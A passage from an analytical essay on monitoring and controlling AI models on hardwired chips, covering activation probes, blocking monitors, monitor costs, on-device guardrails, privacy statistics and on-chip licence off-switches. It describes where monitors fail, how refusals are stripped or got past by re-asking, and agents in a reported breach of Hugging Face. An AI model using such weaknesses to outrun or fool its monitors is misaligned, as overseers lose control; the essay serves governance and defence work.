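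There are two possible ways around the problem. If the operator can read the KV cache, it can train a classifier on that instead, since the chip computes the cache directly from the activations. If the model is spread over several cards, the cards have to send activations to each other, and the server might be able to copy them in transit. The second method wouldn't work on the HC1, because its model fits on a single chip.

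An operator that has the weights as a file can avoid the chip's limitations by running the finished text through a copy of the model on a GPU and reading the activations there. This is practical for the HC1 because its model, Llama 3.1 8B, has open weights and researchers have studied it closely. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model internals, lists a pattern at an early layer of the model that responds to terms about access management and authentication tokens. Goodfire, a company that studies model internals, has released similar tools for Llama models and thinks they could help block jailbreaks. The GPU copy should have the same 3-bit and 6-bit weights as the chip, because rounding changes the activations slightly.

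The GPU only has to do prefill, so an H200 could in theory read 62,500 tokens a second with an eight-billion-weight model, enough to keep up with between three and four HC1s running constantly. At the H200 price and lifetime assumed earlier, this would add about 1 cent per million tokens, which is more than the 0.75 cents Taalas claims it costs to generate them on the HC1. It would also roughly double the energy used per token.

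### When the model is faster than its monitor

If a monitor takes one second to notice a problem and stop the model, a large cloud model running at roughly 60 tokens a second writes another 60 tokens before it stops, while an HC1 writes 17,000. A 10,000-token chain of reasoning takes the cloud model nearly three minutes. The HC1 would finish it in 0.6 seconds, before the monitor reacted.

| | 60 tokens a second | 17,000 tokens a second |
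|---|---|---|
| Tokens written in 1 second | 60 | 17,000 |
| Tokens written in 30 minutes | 108,000 | 30.6 million |
| Time for 10,000 tokens of reasoning | 167 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| Agent steps completed in 30 minutes | about 190 | about 1,750 |

The last row uses the earlier example of an agent that writes 500 tokens at each step and then waits a second for a tool. The HC1 writes 283 times as fast, but the agent completes only about nine times as many steps. Tokens that stay inside the data centre do no harm by themselves, so the number of steps is the better measure of how much damage an agent could do before someone stops it.

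OpenAI claims a day's warning before the Hugging Face breach. If the agents had worked nine times as fast, the warning would have been less than three hours. That is still longer than the hour that OpenAI's two 30-minute targets allow, but it leaves much less time to recover from a missed page or a slow decision.

An operator can use a blocking monitor, which holds back each answer or action until it has finished checking it, so nothing gets through unchecked however fast the model writes. Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, has an optional mode of this kind called auto-review, in which a second model checks any command that needs special permissions before the computer runs it. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the agent runs it tested from the Hugging Face incident. A monitor that reviews logs afterwards cannot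 prevent the first harmful action, but it can take longer and look for patterns across many conversations.

A blocking monitor can be faster than the model it checks because it mostly reads text rather than generating it. An H200 running an eight-billion-weight monitor could read a 10,000-token chain of thought in as little as 0.16 seconds. Checking a 500-token chat answer would take about 8 milliseconds. Cloud services usually display an answer as the model generates it, since at 60 tokens a second the user would otherwise wait more than eight seconds to see a 500-token answer. An HC1 finishes the same answer in 29 milliseconds. Faster generation therefore makes strict monitoring easier for ordinary chat, because the operator could check the whole answer before showing any of it.

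Agents are harder to monitor, because a monitor that has to reason about what it reads must generate tokens of its own. If it generates 200 tokens of reasoning on an H200 at 230 tokens a second, each check takes about 0.9 seconds. A 100-step agent task that takes 103 seconds on an HC1 would then take about 190 seconds if the monitor checked every step. If only 10 steps involved risky commands and the monitor checked only those, the task would take about 112 seconds, which most users would probably accept.

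A monitor that checks whole sequences also has to avoid rereading them at every step. By the end of a 100-step task, the agent has written 50,000 tokens, and a monitor that started from the beginning at each step would read 2.5 million in total. If the monitor keeps its own KV cache, it reads each token only once, but it needs memory to store a cache for every agent it monitors.

### Who pays for the monitor

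If monitoring costs a share $m$ of generation and generation becomes $k$ times cheaper, the monitor's share rises to

$$m' = m k$$

as long as its own price stays the same. A monitor that costs 5 per cent of generation would cost as much as generation if hardwired chips made generation 20 times cheaper. At OpenAI's estimate of 20 per cent, it would cost four times as much.

Taalas claims that its chips are 20 times cheaper to build. The earlier comparison with a busy GPU gives a cost ratio of only 2.7 (0.75 cents per million tokens against 2 cents). The table shows both cases.

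| Monitor's original cost | Generation becomes cheaper by | Monitor's new cost, relative to generation | Total becomes cheaper by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.7 times | 13% | 2.5 times |
| 5% | 20 times | 100% | 10.5 times |
| 20% | 2.7 times | 53% | 2.1 times |
| 20% | 20 times | 400% | 4.8 times |

Monitoring each token costs the same as before, and the total bill still falls in every case, so an operator that could afford monitoring on GPUs can afford it on hardwired chips. But when the monitor accounts for half the bill or more, a competitor that leaves it out can charge half as much or less. Cheaper tokens also encourage people to use more of them, which gives the operator more text to check.

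An operator can save money by checking only a random sample of requests. If it checks 5 per cent of them and the monitor flags every harmful request in the sample, someone who sends 100 harmful requests has a 99.4 per cent chance of being caught at least once. This would work well against attackers who try hundreds of variations of a prompt. Someone who needs only one answer would have a 95 per cent chance of escaping notice, so sampling is a poor defence against rare but very dangerous requests.

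### Hardwiring the monitor

The operator could reduce the cost problem by hardwiring the monitor too. If generation and monitoring both become 20 times cheaper, monitoring again costs 5 per cent as much as generation. The monitor could run on the HC1 itself, since Llama 3.1 8B can classify text when prompted to. The saving would depend on how fast the chip reads. If it reads no faster than it writes, checking an answer takes as long as producing it, and the operator needs a second card for every card that serves customers. If the chip can work on 32 tokens at once, one in each layer, reading could cost about 3 per cent as much as writing.

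Llama 3.1 8B would be a weak monitor for anything complicated. Even GPT-5.6 Sol, a far more capable model, was often too lenient with the agents it reviewed for METR. The HC1's estimated limit of 7,000 tokens would also prevent the model from processing all of a long task. If the same model both wrote and checked the answers, a prompt that misled one copy might well mislead the other.

A more basic drawback is that the operator cannot update a fixed monitor to catch new kinds of misuse. OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards with each launch since February 2026, using automated attackers to search for new jailbreaks and retesting old ones. If attackers found a prompt that a hardwired classifier missed, they could keep using it until the operator replaced the chips. Recurring false alarms would also continue until then. OpenAI kept tuning its monitor for long-running models after launch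 because the first version interrupted too much legitimate work.

If the monitor is a language model, the operator can describe new forms of misuse in the monitor's system prompt, but the model may not recognize attacks invented after its training.

Building only part of the monitor into the hardware would be more practical. The designers could build in the wires that read activations and keep the probes in rewritable memory, so the operator could load new probes whenever researchers discovered a new kind of misuse. One linear probe for each of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers would need about 131,000 numbers in total, or 262 kilobytes at 16 bits, which is as much memory as two tokens of conversation take up in the KV cache. Probes this simple would miss some things that a full model would catch.

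A hardwired monitor could also serve as a first filter, passing only the most suspicious 5 per cent of traffic to an updatable monitor on GPUs. If monitoring all traffic on GPUs would cost as much as generation, monitoring this share would cost 5 per cent as much. Attacks that the filter missed would never reach the GPU monitor, so the operator should also send it a random sample of the remaining traffic.

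## Monitoring when the user holds the chip

All of an operator's checks depend on the prompt reaching a machine that the operator controls. When a model runs on the user's own chip, neither the prompt nor the answer passes through anyone else's server. No company can therefore check the account, screen the request, read the chain of thought, compare today's conversation with last week's, or suspend the service if the user turns out to be preparing a crime.

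The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) describes the same loss for open-weight models. Monitoring, classifiers and user bans all require control over access to the model, which a developer permanently gives up when it publishes the weights. The developer also can't withdraw the model or improve its safeguards after someone finds a weakness. Refusal training stays in the published model, but whoever holds the weights can often remove it.

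When the user holds the chip, how it stores the weights makes no difference to monitoring. Meta, which trained Llama 3.1 8B, receives nothing from a person who runs the model from a file on a laptop or from one who runs it on their own HC1 card. Taalas receives nothing from the card's owner either.

An organisation that holds its own chips can still monitor its staff. A hospital with hardwired cards in its server room could log its doctors' prompts just as a cloud operator could, but nobody outside the hospital would see the logs.

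### A chip compared with a download

| | Open-weight download | User-held hardwired chip |
|---|---|---|
| **Logging** | Only if the holder keeps logs | Only if the holder keeps logs |
| **Revocation** | The developer cannot take copies back | The maker can ask owners to return chips |
| **Modification** | The holder can retrain every weight | The holder can change only adapters and surrounding software |
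| **Copying** | Minutes, at almost no cost | A new chip from the factory, or a laboratory to read the weights |
| **Counting** | Nobody knows how many copies exist | The maker knows how many chips it made, but not who uses them or how |

The maker can't observe a chip in use any more than it can observe a downloaded model. The maker can ask for the chip back, but that doesn't help much, since someone who is misusing it won't return it.

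A chip with adapter memory offers little protection against removing a model's refusals, because that takes only a small adapter. But the chip's owner cannot train the model for weeks on a new subject or replace it with a better one, as the owner of a downloaded model can. *AI baked into silicon* suggests that this limit could make hardwired chips suitable for export. A country could buy a million of them for its public services without depending on a foreign supplier to keep them running, but it could not use them to run a model built for military purposes.

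The need to obtain a physical chip matters most when the model's weights are secret. It gives no protection with the HC1, because anyone who can't get the chip can download its model instead.

### Whether scarcity limits misuse

A limited supply of chips could keep a model away from some people and restrict how much those who have chips can do with it. The restriction on use is weak because hardwired chips are fast. At 17,000 tokens a second, a single HC1 could write about 15 million social media posts of 100 tokens each in a day. A maker that had sold a million such chips would know the upper limit on their combined output, but that limit would be over 1,000 times the 35 trillion tokens a month that AMD cites for current demand.

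*AI baked into silicon* imagines a portable data centre for propaganda, which would be fairly cheap to build. At 50 dollars each, 3,000 devices as fast as TOM, the phone-sized research design, would cost 150,000 dollars, not counting the work of opening and connecting them. Together they would generate almost 10 million tokens a second. This is possible, but a propagandist has little use for so much text, because a single fast card would write more posts than the campaign could publish from believable accounts.

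For 150,000 dollars, the buyer could instead get five H200 GPUs at the price assumed earlier and run a much more capable open-weight model with its refusals removed. The cheap devices would be attractive mainly if they contained a model better than any available for download.

An attacker might not need to buy devices. In 2016, malware called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of internet-connected cameras and routers, mostly by trying factory passwords. If such devices contained language models, an attacker could use each one to write messages and send them from its owner's network address, which would make the messages harder to block. Sales records would not reveal this, because the chips would still be in their owners' homes.

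Scarcity would work better for a large secret model that needs dozens of chips. The seller could check each buyer, as makers of dangerous industrial equipment do. Such checks aren't possible for a consumer product, which people can buy in many shops and resell. Licences built into the chip could help the maker control the chip after the sale.

### Operating systems as gatekeepers

On a phone with a built-in model, an app usually has to get answers through the operating system. Apple's *Foundation Models*, the company's guide for app developers, describes the software that handles these requests on Apple devices. Because the prompt and the answer both pass through this software, Apple can screen them with guardrails, which are filters for unsafe content, and return an error instead of an answer. WWDC Notes' *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models*, a summary of an Apple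 talk, describes two further safeguards that the app's developer supplies: standing instructions to the model and limits on what users can enter.

Apple can change this filtering after it has sold the phone. In the forum thread *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?*, a developer reports that requests that had worked a few weeks earlier began to trigger guardrail errors around the release of iOS 26.5, even with a more permissive setting that Apple provides for some tasks. A phone with a hardwired model could receive the same kind of update.

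Developers also accept contractual duties. A clause reproduced in Law Insider's *Foundation Models Framework Clause Samples* requires them to follow Apple's acceptable use rules and maintain "reasonable guardrails". A developer in *Is programmatic use of fm serve from a distributed macOS app permitted?* quotes a legal notice for a tool that gives other programs on a Mac access to the models. The notice forbids automated use unless Apple expressly permits it.

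The *Apple Intelligence Usage Terms* allow Apple to throttle, suspend or end a person's access, and Apple may judge use to be unreasonable by its volume, frequency and pattern. The terms cover features that run on the phone as well as those that use Apple's servers, but they don't explain how Apple would learn about misuse of a model that runs entirely on the phone. The phone could enforce a limit on volume by itself, without sending Apple what the user had written.

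Very little seems to go back to Apple by default. According to Apple's privacy statement, users can export a report of the requests their device has sent to Private Cloud Compute, but this report is for the user and leaves out requests handled on the device. Apple staff even have to ask developers for examples of wrongly blocked prompts. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, one of them invites developers to share such prompts if they feel comfortable doing so, because this helps Apple find blind spots in its tests.

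Google's arrangement on Android is similar. Apps use the small Gemini Nano model through a system service called AICore, which filters for unsafe content. Google designed AICore to have no direct internet access and to keep no record of prompts or answers after processing them. AICore also limits how much each app can use the model and rejects requests from apps running in the background. These limits would hinder anyone trying to mass-produce text on many phones, although Google would not learn what the person was writing.

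The gatekeeper controls only the built-in model. Apple's framework can also run open-source models that a developer has converted for the device, and Apple's guardrails seem to apply only to Apple's models. A laptop's owner can also run a model outside the framework. A hardwired card in a desktop computer would be just as open, because the owner chooses the operating system and the software that sends prompts to the card.

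### Learning about the crowd

Device makers also collect telemetry, automatic reports on how their products work. Apple's *Device Analytics & Privacy* lists hardware details, performance statistics and data on how people use their devices and apps. Apple either leaves personal data out of these reports or protects it with methods such as differential privacy. If users agree to share analytics, Apple may also use such methods to study trends in the content its AI features process.

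Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about one person from a published answer. Let $M$ be the random procedure that a phone uses to turn private data into a report. In the strict version that protects data before it leaves the phone, any two possible sets of private data $x$ and $x'$ and any report $y$ must satisfy

$$\Pr[M(x) = y] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x') = y]$$

The number $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of the guarantee. When it is small, what the user has done barely changes the probability of any given report, so the report reveals little about that user.

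A simple procedure of this kind is randomised response. The maker asks every phone a yes-or-no question, such as whether its user has typed a certain phrase to the model. Each phone answers truthfully with probability

$$p = \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1 + e^{\varepsilon}}$$

and otherwise gives the opposite answer. With $\varepsilon = 1$, 73 per cent of the answers are true and 27 per cent are false. If nobody among a million users has typed the phrase, the maker still receives about 268,900 yeses, give or take about 440. If 10,000 people have typed it, the maker receives about 273,600, which is clearly more than chance would produce. If 50 people have typed it, the expected increase is 23, and the maker can't distinguish this from noise.

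Apple describes a related method in *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy*. For Genmoji, its custom emoji generator, Apple checks whether a particular fragment of text has appeared on participating phones, and the phones return noisy answers. For email, it uses similar statistics to create artificial messages that resemble real ones overall, without collecting anyone's email. Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview* explains that the phone adds the noise before sending anything. Apple then discards network addresses and combines the reports into totals. MacStories quotes Apple as saying it can understand overall trends without learning what prompts any individual uses.

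A manufacturer could use such statistics to find out that thousands of people had started using the same jailbreak, and then update the filter. But it would have to know roughly which phrase to ask about. The statistics would not identify a small group planning an attack, and a mathematical guarantee that protects each user also protects members of that group. Those members could also decline to share analytics.

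### Checks at outside services

Malware that an agent writes on an offline chip harms nobody until it leaves the computer. To affect other people, the agent usually needs an email account, a payment card or somewhere to publish its code, and the companies that provide these can refuse to serve it. Their checks work whether the agent runs on a laptop, an HC1 or a GPU in a foreign data centre.

Accounts are often harder to get than text. If an email provider allows each account 500 messages a day, an HC1 could write one account's daily quota of 200-token messages in about six seconds. Sending a million messages a day would take 2,000 accounts, and the provider can look for accounts opened in bulk.

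| Check | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system's guardrails | Unsafe prompts and answers in the built-in model | Any other model the user installs |
| Ordinary telemetry | Crashes, performance and patterns of app use | Content of conversations, and users who decline |
| Differentially private statistics | Behaviour shared by thousands of users | Rare misuse, and the identity of anyone involved |
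| Email providers | Mass mailing, known scams, suspicious links | A few carefully personalised messages |
| Banks and payment companies | Stolen cards, unusual purchases, false identities | Victims who make the payment themselves |
| Code hosts | Known malware, leaked passwords, abusive accounts | Code that the user never uploads |

None of the outside companies can read the agent's reasoning or know which model wrote a message, so they have to judge by the action alone, often just before it does harm. A scam that a cloud monitor could recognise at the planning stage might look to the bank like an ordinary transfer.

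The target of an attack can also use AI to protect itself. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A small business is less likely to have the staff and computing power for this.

### What a device-sized model can do

The risk from an unmonitored chip depends on how capable a model it can hold. Small phone models are weak. According to WWDC Notes, Apple advises that its on-device model is best for simple tasks and unsuitable for factual questions, mathematics or writing code. *AI baked into silicon* argues that the cheapest chips, which will spread the furthest, will also be the least capable.

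Larger personal computers can run much better models. The hosted version of Qwen 3.5 Flash, which has 35 billion weights, scores 144.9 on Epoch AI's index of May 2026. The original GPT-4 of March 2023 scores 126.0, and Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's largest model in May 2025, scores 143.4. Qwen and Claude are about equal on this measure, since their error ranges overlap almost completely. At 4 bits per weight, a model of Qwen's size occupies 17.5 gigabytes, which fits on a good laptop. A model that size would need five HC1-sized chips, or two of the 20-billion-weight chips that Taalas planned.

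Several groups have estimated how long it takes open models to reach the level of the best closed ones:

| Estimate | What it compares | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, August 2025 | Models that fit on one gaming GPU, general ability | 6 to 12 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open models of any size, general ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open models of any size, general ability | 4 months |
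| AISI, releases of January to September 2025 | Open models, cyber tasks | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |

The gaming GPU in the first estimate cost under 2,500 dollars. Epoch AI warns that developers more often tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the delay in real use may be longer. *How far behind are open models* finds a similar problem with models of all sizes and concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applies to the four-month estimate, the true delay would be closer to eight months.

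AISI tested abilities more directly related to misuse. It gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a vulnerability, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. A longer test involved a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older, but the network had no defenders. Safeguards hardly interfered with the testing. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

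Both models are too large for a single hardwired chip, so AISI's estimate does not mean that a gadget will have these abilities in seven months. It also does not show that open models will soon match the strongest closed ones. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a later joint test by AISI and CAISI, which found Kimi K3 ahead of GLM-5.2 but still far behind the leading American models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

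Even a model behind the frontier can be dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an experiment from October 2026 in which GLM 5.3 used published security fixes for the Firefox browser to identify the flaws they repaired. It produced working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. The researchers wanted to measure the danger and did not attack anyone.

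Hardwiring would speed up any model that fits on the chip. Each run in AISI's longer test could use up to 100 million tokens. At 21 tokens a second, a phone would take 55 days to generate that many, while an HC1 would take 98 minutes. The real difference would be smaller because the total includes text the model reads. For now, the HC1's small model and short memory rule out this kind of task. Someone who wants an unmonitored model for cyberattacks would do much better running a downloaded model on a few GPUs.

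### Known misuse

Criminals already use models that no provider monitors. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse material from the web, warned that offenders were downloading open image models and producing such material offline. These models generate images rather than text, but providers can't monitor either kind when it runs offline.

That year, criminals also sold access to WormGPT, a chatbot for writing fraudulent emails. It was reportedly based on GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, smaller than the model in the HC1. WormGPT's sellers ran it as an online service, so they received the users' prompts, but they wanted the fraud to succeed.

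In 2025 the security company ESET found a program that used a local copy of OpenAI's 20-billion-weight open model to write scripts for stealing and encrypting files. Researchers at New York University then explained that it was their own prototype, not a real attack. The program showed that malware can use a model without contacting a provider that might block it.

Cases like these probably understate how often people misuse local models, so a small number of them is weak evidence that misuse is rare. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic can search their logs for misuse and publish what they find, but misuse of a local model usually comes to light only when investigators seize a computer, read a criminal forum or find the finished malware.

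### The case for unmonitored devices

Privacy advocates would count the absence of a monitor as a benefit. A patient can ask about an illness without creating a record that an insurer might obtain. A journalist can search leaked documents without sending a source's name to a company that a court could order to disclose it. A cloud provider that cooperates with the government may endanger a dissident more than anything the model could write. A local model doesn't protect the chat history if the police seize the phone, but it prevents anyone from collecting the conversations of millions of people at once.

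AISI also recognises advantages in open-weight models. People can run them privately and adapt them, and no provider can change or withdraw a model they depend on. Developers who build apps for Apple devices describe problems with such a change in *Foundation Models*, a forum thread about the test version of iOS 27. They complain that the new built-in model refuses legitimate health questions. One of them makes a journaling app that works without trouble on iOS 26. These refusals don't help people who write about illness or depression in a private diary.

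Governments could try to restore monitoring by requiring phones to inspect conversations and report suspicious ones. In 2021, Apple proposed a similar system that would check photos on iPhones for known images of child abuse before they were uploaded to its cloud storage. Security researchers and civil-liberties groups objected that governments could force Apple to search for other material, such as political images. Apple abandoned the plan in 2022.

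Scanning would also produce many false accusations. Suppose 10 million people each have 10 conversations a day with a local model, and 100 of these 100 million conversations are dangerous. A scanner that catches 90 per cent of the dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest would raise about 100,000 false alarms a day to find 90 real cases, so only about one alarm in 1,100 would be correct. Cloud providers have the same problem, but their customers have chosen to send their conversations to a company. The people the scanner is meant to catch could also avoid it by installing a different model.

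Supporters of open models also argue that they help defenders. The Next Web quotes Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, who thinks a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article, Papadatos, considers this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, which is faster than a hospital can change its own.

How much society loses by leaving personal devices unmonitored depends on the kind of harm. Spam, fraud and most hacking pass through other people's systems, where someone can still stop them. But a user can learn how to make a weapon just by reading the model's answer, without touching anyone else's system. Today's device-sized models probably offer little help with making weapons, so the privacy of millions of ordinary users seems worth more than what a monitor on their phones would catch. This judgement would change if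 a small model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon.

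## Controls built into the chip itself

If a small model ever became that dangerous, nobody could rely on an operator to stop it on a user's own chip. Some researchers have proposed that chips enforce rules themselves. Knight (2024), in *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay*, describes an early proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. A regulator would issue expiring licences and could cut off a chip by refusing to renew its licence. This proposal and most later ones were meant for general-purpose AI chips, so they need changes to work on a hardwired one.

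### What a chip could enforce

A chip could be designed to run only with a valid licence. It could also limit its own speed, which takes only a counter and a clock. Capping a chip as fast as the HC1 at 100 tokens a second would cut its maximum daily output from about 1.5 billion tokens to 8.6 million, and it would still write much faster than its owner could read. However, the cap would also take away the speed that is the main reason to buy such a chip.

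A chip can prove its identity through attestation. The factory gives the chip a private key. A verifier later sends it a random number, and the chip returns that number in a statement about itself, signed with the key. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs already do this. ServerNews' *NVIDIA представила платформу Fleet Intelligence для мониторинга парка ИИ-ускорителей* describes how Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service checks that a GPU runs an approved version of its firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip.

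The same exchange can show roughly where a chip is. A server at a known place sends the random number and times the signed reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that takes time $t$ limits the distance $d$ to

$$d \le \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light, 300 kilometres per millisecond. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is no more than 750 kilometres away. It can't be in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, because the reply would take at least 30 milliseconds. The holder can delay a reply but can't speed it up, so cheating only makes the chip seem farther away. The check fails if someone copies the private key to a device near the server.

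Finally, a chip could keep a record that nobody can change unnoticed. For each new entry $e_i$, it calculates

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)$$

where $H$ is a hash function, which reduces any data to a short fingerprint. The chip has to store only the latest fingerprint, typically 32 bytes, and the log itself can be in ordinary storage. If the holder alters or deletes an old entry, the fingerprints no longer match. An inspector would know that someone had changed the log but couldn't recover what it used to contain.

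| Control | What the chip needs | Without a connection | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | A public key, a random number generator and a counter | Works until the allowance runs out | Doesn't depend on what the user does with the model |
| Speed limit | A counter and a clock | Works | Slows legitimate use too |
| Proof of identity | A private key | Works if an inspector visits | A thief who extracts the key can impersonate the chip |
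| Location check | A private key and a network link | Doesn't work | Gives a distance, not an address |
| Tamper-evident record | A private key and a little memory | Works | Nobody learns anything until someone reads the log |

### An off-switch made of thousands of parts

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives a detailed design for enforcing licences. It scatters thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip. Each block controls a simple but necessary operation, such as an addition or the routing of data, and works independently of the others:

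1. The block generates a random 128-bit number, called a nonce.
2. The chip sends the nonce to an authoriser, such as a regulator, usually through the chip's owner.
3. The authoriser signs a licence for that nonce with a private key and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key in mask ROM. If the signature is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
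5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops the operation it controls.

The nonce prevents the owner from using an old licence again. Suppose a million chips with 10,000 blocks each receive two licences per block every day for five years. That makes about $3.7 \times 10^{13}$ licences, and the chance that a new nonce matches any of the earlier ones is

$$\frac{3.7 \times 10^{13}}{2^{128}} \approx 10^{-25}$$

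Petrie uses renewal because a thief could easily block an "off" signal by disconnecting the chip from the internet and putting it in a shielded room. With renewal, the chip stops unless it keeps receiving permission, so isolating it makes it stop sooner.

The signature-checking circuit takes up most of a block. Petrie estimates that it needs about 9,000 logic gates, and rounds the whole block up to 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them.

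As with signed adapters, the chip needs only a public key, so it contains no secret for an attacker to extract. But quantum computers may one day work out the private key from the public one, so Petrie suggests adding some blocks that use other methods. In one method, which needs no cryptography, the factory stores 10,000 secret bits in the block and gives the authoriser a copy. Each monthly licence then has to contain 50 of these bits, which the block picks at random. After five years, an eavesdropper would know up to half of the secret and would have to guess about 25 bits of a new licence. At one attempt a second, trying all $2^{25}$ combinations would take about a year. However, these blocks do contain a secret, and researchers have already read secrets from a similar kind of memory in the Raspberry Pi's RP2350 chip.

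Petrie does not report manufacturing a chip. He acknowledges that the blocks could complicate a chip's layout, that a faulty block could stop a legitimate user, and that new hardware takes years to design and even longer to replace existing hardware.

### FlexHEG and rules that can change

An earlier and more ambitious proposal, *Interim Report* by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), introduced flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with its memory and a second processor that has access to all data going in and out. The second processor could enforce any rule written into its firmware, such as a limit on the computation used to train a model. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secrets and permanently disable the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses.

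Several parties, such as governments, would control the rules together. The processor would accept new firmware only if a set number of them had signed it, and would block the AI chip if the owner didn't install an update about every three months. Owners could always return to a permanently approved set of basic rules, so that governments couldn't use updates to tighten the rules indefinitely. One of these basic rules might limit only how many chips can work together.

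The proposal has since become more flexible. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) makes automatic enforcement optional, so a chip could instead just prove claims about its use to other parties. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) discusses adding the technology to existing hardware or using only firmware or software.

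FlexHEG is still mostly an idea. The 2024 report mentions work on a demonstration device costing less than $5,000 and not intended to meet all the security requirements. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the modules conceptual and recommends developing simpler offline licences in parallel. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 hardware controls and finds that on-chip metering, including Petrie's off-switch and FlexHEG, is plausible but has no working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development, then 4 more years for the chips to become widespread.

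*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) is more optimistic because trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor, can already provide, or nearly provide, some of FlexHEG's functions.

### What changes when the model is fixed

The base model on a hardwired chip is easier to verify than the one on a GPU. A GPU could be running any model, so attestation has to cover the weights in its memory as well as the chip's identity. Confirming that a chip is a genuine HC1 is enough to establish that its base model is Llama 3.1 8B, because it can't contain any other.

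A verifier might not need a private key in the chip, because the HC1's speed is hard to imitate. The verifier could send a fresh prompt, ask for 5,000 tokens with the highest-scoring token chosen each time, and compare the answer with a reference chip's. An HC1 would finish in about 0.3 seconds, while an H200 with 4-bit weights would need at least 4 seconds, even at its theoretical limit. The holder could still cheat by forwarding the prompt to a real HC1 elsewhere. Nobody seems to have tried such a test.

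The type of chip does not reveal which adapter, system prompt or token-picking software is in use. A signed statement would have to include a fingerprint of the adapter, and the chip would have to accept only adapters with a valid signature. The speed test would also detect an adapter that changed the answer, but the holder could load a different one immediately after the test.

Many of FlexHEG's rules concern training, such as limits on computation or data and required tests during training. These don't apply to a hardwired chip, because it can't train its base model. Measuring use is also simpler, because a hardwired chip does nearly the same work for every token, and one protected token counter would measure most of what matters about its use. A GPU performs many kinds of work, and Ansari considers its existing performance counters too easy to tamper with.

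The off-switch would need changes to work on a hardwired model. On a GPU, an attacker might write a program that uses only circuits without security blocks. A hardwired model always sends its data along the same fixed paths, so an attacker can't do this. But language models tolerate small errors, so if a block controlled only a few of the model's billions of weights, the model might work almost as well without them. Designers should therefore put the blocks where every token has to pass, such as the connections between layers.

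Each model could also have its own licence key at little extra cost, because the factory already prints new metal layers for each model and could include the public key in them. A stolen private key would then unlock only the chips with that model. Petrie suggests model-specific licences as future work for general-purpose chips, but if each hardwired model had its own key, its licences would already be specific to that model.

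An off-switch disables only the chip, so it would do little to prevent misuse of an open-weight model like the HC1's, which people can also run on other hardware. It could help with a model whose weights are secret, at least until someone managed to read them from the chip's metal.

### Offline, cheap and critical devices

Petrie designed his off-switch to stop the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more data-centre chips. A GPU in a data centre is usually busy, so an allowance of operations runs out after a predictable number of days. On a consumer device with a chip as fast as the HC1, an allowance for one day of continuous use would last someone who uses 100,000 tokens a day about 40 years. A device maker would have to issue much smaller allowances or add a clock.

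Eighteen million tokens would be enough for a device that is offline for six months, but an owner who wanted to misuse the chip could generate them all in 18 minutes. A limit of 100 tokens a second would stretch this to about two days. A more immediate problem is that Petrie's allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. After a power cut, a medical monitor in a remote clinic would not work until it got a new licence.

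The designers could fix this by storing the count permanently. If the chip burned one tiny fuse for every 10,000 tokens, it would need about 1,800 fuses for the six months. Petrie notes that such fuses depend on a high-voltage source outside the block, so an attacker might try to stop the chip from burning them.

Sending licences to millions of cheap devices would be fairly easy. With 1,000 blocks per device, each renewal would involve about 16 kilobytes of nonces and 64 kilobytes of signatures. A million devices renewing daily would exchange 80 gigabytes a day and need nearly 12,000 signatures a second, which a modest group of servers could probably handle. Chip area could be a bigger problem. At the HC1's density, 10,000 blocks would take up about 6 square millimetres, which is less than 1 per cent of the HC1 but 11 per cent of the phone-sized TOM. A cheap chip would have to use fewer blocks,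 which would make it easier to attack.

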